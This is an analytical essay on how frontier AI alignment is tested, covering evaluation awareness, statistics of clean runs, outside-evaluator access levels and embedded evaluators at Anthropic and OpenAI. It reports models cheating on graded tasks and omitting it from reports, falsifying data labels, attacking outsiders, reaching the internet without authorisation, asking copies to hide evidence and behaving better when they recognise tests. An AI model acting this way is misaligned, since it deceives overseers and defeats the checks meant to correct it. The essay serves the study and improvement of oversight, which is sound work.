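A company could disclose all of these choices. The effect of evaluation awareness is harder to disclose because the company itself may not know it.

The 43% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret, according to cheema, who also criticized the company for not estimating how awareness changed the model's behavior. The figure covers only transcripts in which awareness was linked to a specific choice, so the total share with some awareness could be higher.

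As a rough calculation, suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts, and that awareness of being tested completely prevented misbehavior in 43% of them. All the failures then come from the other 57%, where the rate is 3.5%. If the two groups of scenarios were equally tempting, a model that never recognized a test would misbehave 3.5% of the time overall. That correction would be significant but not disastrous. It could be much larger if the scenarios that models recognize most easily are also the most tempting, which is plausible because an obvious chance to do something terrible looks like a test.

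Anthropic has made this kind of estimate before, for Mythos Preview, by steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening patterns in its internal activity while it works. *Section 4b* reports that weakening the patterns associated with being tested made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. In some conditions, its average score for such cooperation rose from about 1.2 to about 1.55. The steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Mythos Preview did better overall than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

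So an estimate is feasible, and for that model it was fairly comforting. But we can't assume it holds for Mythos 5.2, because the effect seems to vary between models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering several open-source reasoning models toward and away from test awareness significantly affected their safety behavior, and that the effect differed between models. Apollo Research has also found that removing awareness increases covert misbehavior (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

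An outsider without access to a model's internals can try simply telling the model that it is being tested. In a honeypot that Claude models often cheated on, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If that pattern held generally, part of Fable 5.2's advantage on alignment tests would come from recognizing the tests.

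This is a small piece of evidence, though. peralice calls the work "very tentative" and did it in a couple of days. Because such tests are expensive, peralice tested only one honeypot and one added line, picked as the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments. The line was far more explicit than anything a model would normally see. peralice dropped the post's original title, which had called Fable 5.2 paranoid, after a reader's comment raised doubts.

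A more innocent explanation is that the model may take a sentence about measuring behavior as a sign that the user cares how it gets the result, just as an employee might follow the rules more carefully after hearing that the boss cares about them. But Fable 5.1 mostly ignored the same information, so something did change between it and Fable 5.2. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a weakness in its scoring, and the model exploited the weakness. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

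METR, an outside reviewer, named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

### Why did newer Claude models stop attacking?

AISI found the sharpest improvement in any of these tests, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic studied the July incident separately, with different methods, and also found that newer models behaved far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they "cannot confidently attribute" the drop to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs.

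These positions are closer than they sound, since "may have contributed" allows for other causes. The reasons models gave for stopping fit Anthropic's view. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model that behaved well only because it had spotted a test might give the same reasons.

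The size of the drop also suggests that awareness does not fully explain it. Suppose Mythos 5.1 voiced suspicion in 90% of its runs and all its attacks came from the other 10%. Its attack rate in those runs would still be only 3%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5.

This reasoning has two weak points. A model might become suspicious just when it gets an opportunity to attack, in which case the runs without suspicion would be the ones that offered nothing to attack. It could also recognize a test without writing that down. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, although it had rarely mentioned this while working. Some real improvement seems likely, but AISI is right not to quantify it.

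A different kind of suspicion can make the measured rate too high instead. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret.

Excusing misbehavior on these grounds would be a mistake. In the original incident, Mythos 5 claimed that the developer it was attacking was simulated, but the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often supported this claim with bad arguments, such as treating a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as proof that the developer was an AI agent. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They recommend that testers treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

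### Counting only what the model admits

Some scores depend on what a model writes about its own conduct, and these can improve without a matching change in what it does. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of 100 tasks and openly discusses it in 30 of those 40. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut it mentions in its written reasoning. Afterward, the model still takes 40 shortcuts but discusses only 10 of them.

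Anyone counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would report a fall of two thirds, although the model cheats as often as before. The unmentioned shortcuts, which are harder to find, have risen from 10 to 30. A developer can avoid this by not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. That choice hurts the developer's image, because its transcripts will contain more admissions of bad behavior than those of a company that trains its models not to make them.

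The problem can arise without any such penalty. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably disclose it. A judge that looks only for admissions will miss some of the cheating. It needs to compare the model's account of its work with what the model did, including the commands it ran and the files it changed.

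### What the companies say, and why some tests stay private

The companies do not dispute most of this. Anthropic publishes its awareness measurements, including ones that make its newest models look harder to test. It also asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Awareness would stop mattering if training fully achieved this, but stating the aim is not evidence that training has achieved it. Google and OpenAI have tried to make their tests more realistic. Krakovna and colleagues report low rates of evaluation awareness in honeypots they built inside real Google code, and OpenAI's production evaluations start from real conversations.

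Realistic material of this kind is often confidential. OpenAI can't freely publish its users' conversations, and some of Anthropic's audit sessions contain internal code. Publishing even an invented scenario can spoil it as a test, because companies train models on internet text and a later model may have read it. Cam (2026) argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* that labs should also filter details of specific evaluations out of their training data. Cam, who works on the problem with the research group Geodesic, acknowledges that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

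Developers have good reason to keep test scenarios secret, because a future model that had seen them might recognize the test. That reason doesn't apply to the number of scenarios of each kind, the failure rate for each kind, the checkpoint tested or the threshold for a failure. Publishing these would let readers redo the weighting.

Outsiders can also read confidential material under agreed terms. After the July incident, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

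## What can outside evaluators test before a release?

Before a release, outside evaluators can usually find out whether a model often misbehaves in the situations they set up. They can say much less about rare failures, or about a model that behaves well because it has recognized the test. How much they learn depends on what the company lets them see and how long they have.

### Levels of access

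*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access that companies give, or could give, outside evaluators. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but most of its analysis also applies to alignment.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server, and the model fails. It may lack the skill, it may have refused, or a safety filter may have blocked its answer. It may also have failed on purpose to look harmless, which would be a serious sign of misalignment. An evaluator with only the public interface can't easily tell these explanations apart, because the product's safeguards hide what the underlying model would do. Usage limits may also keep the evaluator from running the test enough times to measure reliably how often the model fails. If the model is already public,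 the result comes too late to affect the release.

Reading a model's raw chain of thought helps evaluators catch deliberate failure and deception that its final answer conceals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol often downplayed or omitted its cheating in messages to the user, though it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning. UK AISI had the full chain of thought for Sol but not for the older models it used as a baseline, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that rely on the reasoning.

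Evaluators can use a version without safeguards to test what a model can do when refusals and filters don't block it. If this version can break into a server and the public version can't, the safeguards probably stopped it. But evaluators still need the public version to measure alignment, since removing a model's safety training may also change its other tendencies.

Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text. They class fine-tuning as grey-box access. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model on examples of successful jailbreaks may bring out a hidden ability, or a harmful tendency that safety training had covered up. Grey-box access also includes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which let an evaluator estimate how likely a bad answer is without waiting for one to appear.

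An evaluator with white-box access can read and change the model's internal activity. The evaluator can then look for patterns associated with lying and for behavior that ordinary tests did not trigger, such as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input. Black-box testing is unreliable for finding backdoors because the evaluator would have to happen to try the right input. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

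Internal documents mainly help evaluators avoid misreading results. The system prompt may show that a refusal came from a standing instruction. Full reports and transcripts of the company's own tests can show that a low published rate came from a weak test. Companies have sometimes offered much less, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Documents can't replace access to the model, because a backdoor is very hard to find from the outside even with the complete training data.

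Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

| Access level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text output, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of training data, company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning and word probabilities | Adds a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
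| 3 | Adds full access to internal activity | Adds complete internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual evaluations have often fallen well short of even the first level. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to run existing tests and have little time to design new ones or repeat any that went wrong.

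### From two pilots to routine testing

Outside testing of this kind began with METR's forerunner, ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 and an early Claude in 2023. The next entry on METR's list of evaluations is GPT-4o, in August 2024. A 2024 critique argued that the labs hardly used outside evaluators. It found only one recent case of a lab giving an outside evaluator a model before release, which was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with UK AISI.

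Such tests are now common. METR lists 11 more evaluations done in partnership with AI developers since that gap. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 system cards that Apollo contributed to between August 2024 and October 2026, 13 of them for OpenAI and the rest for Anthropic, Google and Meta. But an evaluator invited to test a model may still not give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

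### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after METR and Apollo had tested it. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. This was far more access than METR had for GPT-4.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would grade it on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

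The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

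METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent test depended partly on the company's own numbers.

The test focused on capabilities because METR thought they were still the more important limit on catastrophic risk. On alignment, METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, monitored the model's use inside the company, and told METR about incidents. METR reasoned that if these practices exposed cheating and concealment, they would probably also expose worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

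This argument works better for clumsy misbehavior than for careful misbehavior. Some of the incidents were already worrying because they included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether a model is evading detection, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

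Apollo tested Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and did not find evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier OpenAI models. Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI cautions that Sol may have been just as aware of being tested but shown it less.

In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, Sol was also completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that adjusts its behavior to suit the wrong test could look better or worse than it is. In a more direct test for sandbagging, Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy did not drop.

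### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

METR and OpenAI do not say how long those two tests of Sol took. For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought at high volume on two of those days.

In a task that simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the test was short and the model often recognized it as a test. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. A company could easily have presented the same results as a 200-fold improvement in honesty.

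Apollo did not have access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared these figures with GPT-5.5's, which was 28% at the first of those settings. Apollo had presumably lost that access since July, because the 16% figure for Sol depends on reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.5's rate was 43% in the earlier test, so these percentages evidently vary a lot with the checkpoint, the scenarios and the settings.

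Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested significantly more, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Access to the raw chain of thought is much less useful to evaluators if the model is writing it for them to read.

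Argon also came close to the maximum score on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the human baselines. A test that a model has nearly maxed out can't measure how much more the model could do. So Apollo was less sure both of Argon's good behavior and of how much damage it could do if it behaved badly.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and sees no misbehavior. If the runs are independent and the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, more than 95% of such 300-run tests would show misbehavior at least once.

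If (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* is small, then *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

| Runs with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

Small tests can rule out frequent failures, but they can easily miss rarer ones that matter at scale. Seven clean runs would be enough to rule out a failure rate like Sol's 36% on the same task. With Astra's rate of 0.17%, an evaluator who did 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no failures. To show that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, an evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

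The bound also applies only to situations like the ones tested, which can be a narrow range. Apollo ran Astra on the labeling task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified nothing, so the upper bound for those runs is 0.015%. Without the explanation, its falsification rate was 11 times that bound. The bound is correct, but it only covers prompts that explain the harm, and most users won't explain it.

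The wording of the instructions had a bigger effect in UK AISI's simulated hacking tests of Astra. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outsiders or did something similar in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. The starting point can also matter. In other scenarios, UK AISI had models take over research work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI urges caution about the results because models increasingly recognize tests and its scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehavior.

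Repeating the same scenarios adds little coverage. If an evaluator runs 10 scenarios 30 times each, and each scenario either always provokes misbehavior or never does, the 300 runs amount to only 10 observations. Even if none of the 10 provokes misbehavior, up to about 26% of similar scenarios could still do so, at 95% confidence.

The 1% bound for 300 clean runs also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound rises to 2%. Better access helps here because a grader that can read the chain of thought will miss less of the kind of cheating that Sol left out of its messages.

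More runs don't correct for evaluation awareness. If the model recognizes the test in every run, even a tight bound applies only to its behavior in situations it recognizes as tests.

### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, argues that evaluators need tools to measure and suppress this awareness.

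In one experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the model's rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3's awareness of being tested was hiding much of its misbehavior. The researchers could measure this only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

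Editing the reasoning works only if the model writes its suspicions down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Later, using a technique that translates internal activity into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model never mentioned it. An evaluator who had only the chain of thought would have missed nearly all of this.

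Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activity. If a company steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

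That last principle, that a company shouldn't rely on evidence it denies to the people checking its work, is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't require proof that white-box methods are reliable. The methods are still immature. The gap between 6.5% and 16% suggests that estimates of hidden awareness depend heavily on the model and the technique. An evaluator who borrows the company's steering tool also has to trust that it suppresses awareness without changing anything else. White-box work is also slow, so three days might achieve very little.

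### Is the final checkpoint too late?

Even unlimited access to the final checkpoint would not reveal what earlier versions did inside the company. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argues that this is why tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face hack. A company that learns of a deep flaw a few days before launch also has little time to retrain the model and a strong incentive to decide that the flaw is tolerable.

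OpenAI has since begun running some of its own checks earlier. Before Astra could be used widely as a coding agent inside the company, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. In effect, the company accepts that the risk begins before release, although these tests are its own.

Testing earlier has a drawback too, because the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues point out that even during a 20-day evaluation, a model may change so much that the results no longer describe the version the company releases. Unless it delays the launch, a company can give evaluators either plenty of time with an early version or a few days with the final one.

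### Security and staff time

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may work out a model's size and parts of its design. With full white-box access, someone might reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

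These objections are much stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Evaluators can read the raw chain of thought or test an early checkpoint online while the model stays on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site work for more sensitive material. They think companies could offer the second access level today without significant security risks. Full white-box access is harder to offer because the privacy tools that might make it safe are still too inefficient for very large models.

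Outside tests also take up engineers' time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. A person familiar with the arrangement attributed much of this to Anthropic rebuilding its systems while METR needed a stable connection, and to both organizations repeatedly changing their contacts. Problems like these should shrink as testing becomes routine.

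OpenAI has also shown that it can support longer tests. Before it released GPT-5.6, four private firms spent more than a month looking for ways around the model's safeguards, using a special connection that showed them the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed problems as the firms found them, so giving them access improved the product. A developer has less reason to give an alignment evaluator more time, because three more weeks of testing may produce only a more confident answer, and possibly an unwelcome one.

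## What do evaluators working inside the companies get to see?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see unreleased models, training records and some of the company's own test results. How much they see depends on the company. Anthropic says a team from METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, while OpenAI gives each evaluator a narrower set of models and records for a particular assessment.

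Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this kind of work an embedded assessment. The evaluators are independent of the company but have employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already do something similar.

The practice of having evaluators work inside companies is less than a year old in AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described the usual arrangement for outside testers. By default, they got models that OpenAI meant to release, and they got deeper access only if the evaluation required it. Even testers with deeper access could learn little about how OpenAI's staff were using a model or what the company did when the model misbehaved.

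### METR's pilot with four companies

Evaluators gained wider access in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot risk assessment. METR, which published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

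Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, whether or not the public could use them, and to the models' raw chains of thought. METR still tested the models remotely. Because it was assessing the companies rather than a single model, it didn't have to fit its work around a launch date.

The companies also gave METR information that no test of a model could reveal, including how their staff used AI agents, how they monitored those agents and how fast progress was going. They privately reported some incidents, shared information about how the models were built, and stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

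These details affect how far an evaluator can trust a chain of thought. If a model could reason at length without writing anything down, it could plan something harmful without the plan appearing in its chain of thought. METR concluded from the architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could reason this way, but it relied on what the companies told it about whether training had made the reasoning look better than it was.

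METR concluded overall that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make one that could survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR said that earlier projects, which had less access, had needed caveats that this conclusion did not.

METR judged the agents' motives from real incidents, cheating in its own tasks, and the incentives that the companies' training methods created. With access to this better evidence, it put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on propensity benchmarks, the kind of score that companies publish with each new model.

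The pilot covered only one month, and METR relied on the companies to describe their own practices. But some of the wider access carried over into ordinary testing. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to key parts of the pilot's questionnaire. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

Meanwhile, a few evaluators had begun working on site. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried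 out by one METR employee and one from Redwood. These projects were all small and narrow, and none was a general review of a company's alignment tests.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made much broader promises. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices.

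Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained a few days later that embedded evaluators would have "access comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The consulting firm Accenture would be one of the evaluators, and its work would include alignment assessments.

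OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on September 12. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but did not make the same commitment.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because an accountant and a senior alignment researcher at the same company see very different things. Charnock and colleagues more usefully suggest that an evaluator should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and should get anything else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. By that standard, an evaluator who can read only documents the company selected does not have employee-like access,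 even if they work in the company's offices on a company laptop.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, requires less than Altman's pledge. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that commitment by having an outside firm test a finished model remotely, as several companies were already doing. Whether OpenAI has kept its word therefore depends a lot on whether it is judged by the Accord or by Altman's pledge.

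### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

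Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the team's day-to-day access but not its authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which builds tools for reading models' internal activity. Each has its own assignment and permissions.

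| Evaluator | Duration | Models | Data | Contact with staff | Excluded or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic's models | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Roughly, whatever those risk teams cannot see |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, records of training changes, monitoring systems, flagged behavior | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Internal messaging |
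| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful, including at least one internal-only model | Selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | A point of contact for disputes | Internal messaging; published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | Not in the listed access | Internal messaging; other training runs |
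| Goodfire at OpenAI | Ongoing collaboration | Models in training | The models' internal activity | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Internal messaging |

Apollo Research has the broadest of the four assignments. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work within OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They will assess the four claims about subversion, from training to detection, that Apollo had already said a developer should be able to make. Six people working for four months is about 24 person-months, whereas Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

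METR's assignment at OpenAI covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for the results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest such run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the run and test several checkpoints from it. Testing checkpoints directly addresses the problem that a score for the released model may not describe earlier versions, though only for this run.

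Of the pilots, the one with Transluce bears most directly on published alignment scores. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will review the quality and scope of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can read many old transcripts and run some tests of their own. They could regrade a sample of the transcripts to see how often the judge was wrong, and check whether the scenarios gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave.

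Transluce will see only selected tests, so selective disclosure could mislead it as well as the public. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is a useful protection, but only for tests that Transluce knows about or thinks to ask for.

Unlike the other three pilots, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. But it will probably be less useful than the other pilots to someone outside OpenAI who wants to check a score.

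### Is OpenAI's access employee-like?

Critics say that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce has said the same of its own pilot. In its announcement, Transluce says that working inside OpenAI will give it information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but that this is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access.

Much of the criticism is about contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo can talk to some of them, but if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches someone from Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

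This is a serious limitation because evaluators mostly use documents to answer questions they already know to ask. Someone reading the results of ten tests may not know that OpenAI abandoned an eleventh, but the person who ran it would. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots". They are less likely to do so if they have to ask permission first, especially to discuss something that would embarrass the company.

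Employees may also hold back for reasons other than the pilots' written rules. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They said the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside safety organizations as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if they are right that former colleagues are afraid, approving more interviewees would only partly solve the problem.

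Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which could show what staff thought of a test before anyone prepared an explanation for an outsider. The messages would also contain much private and commercial information unrelated to alignment, so OpenAI has a reasonable case for not sharing them all, though that case is weaker for channels devoted to the tests under review.

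In its reply to NPR, OpenAI said there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

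OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But Altman had already chosen a standard by promising employee-like access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord, but reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from the stronger promise. He also welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and hopes they will lead to something better.

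Some of the restrictions have good precedents. Charnock and colleagues point out that a country must consent to each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, and that those inspectors can visit only agreed points within a site. European Central Bank inspectors work in locked offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. OpenAI's right to vet Transluce's staff doesn't by itself make the assessment less independent, if OpenAI uses that right to screen out security risks and conflicts of interest rather than likely critics.

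AI companies also have particular reasons for caution, since an evaluator working in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment and might later take a job with a competitor. The usual remedies are to separate evaluators from unrelated work and to require a waiting period before they join a rival. OpenAI's announcement includes a section on such waiting periods. These measures are better than withholding alignment tests because they protect the company's secrets without limiting which tests an evaluator can read.

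The critics seem right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Its arrangement differs most clearly from Anthropic's in who has to justify a decision about access. METR's team at Anthropic starts with roughly what the company's risk staff can see, while evaluators at OpenAI start with a list and have to persuade the company to add to it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

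Anthropic's arrangement has had less public criticism, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. METR's access is roughly equal to the risk teams', so if those teams did not know about a training problem in another part of the company, METR might not learn of it either.

### What inside access can add

Outside scrutiny has already changed a basic alignment metric, a company's count of its own incidents. Anthropic first disclosed three cases in which its models got onto the internet through misconfigured cybersecurity test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident of unauthorized access that its first search had missed.

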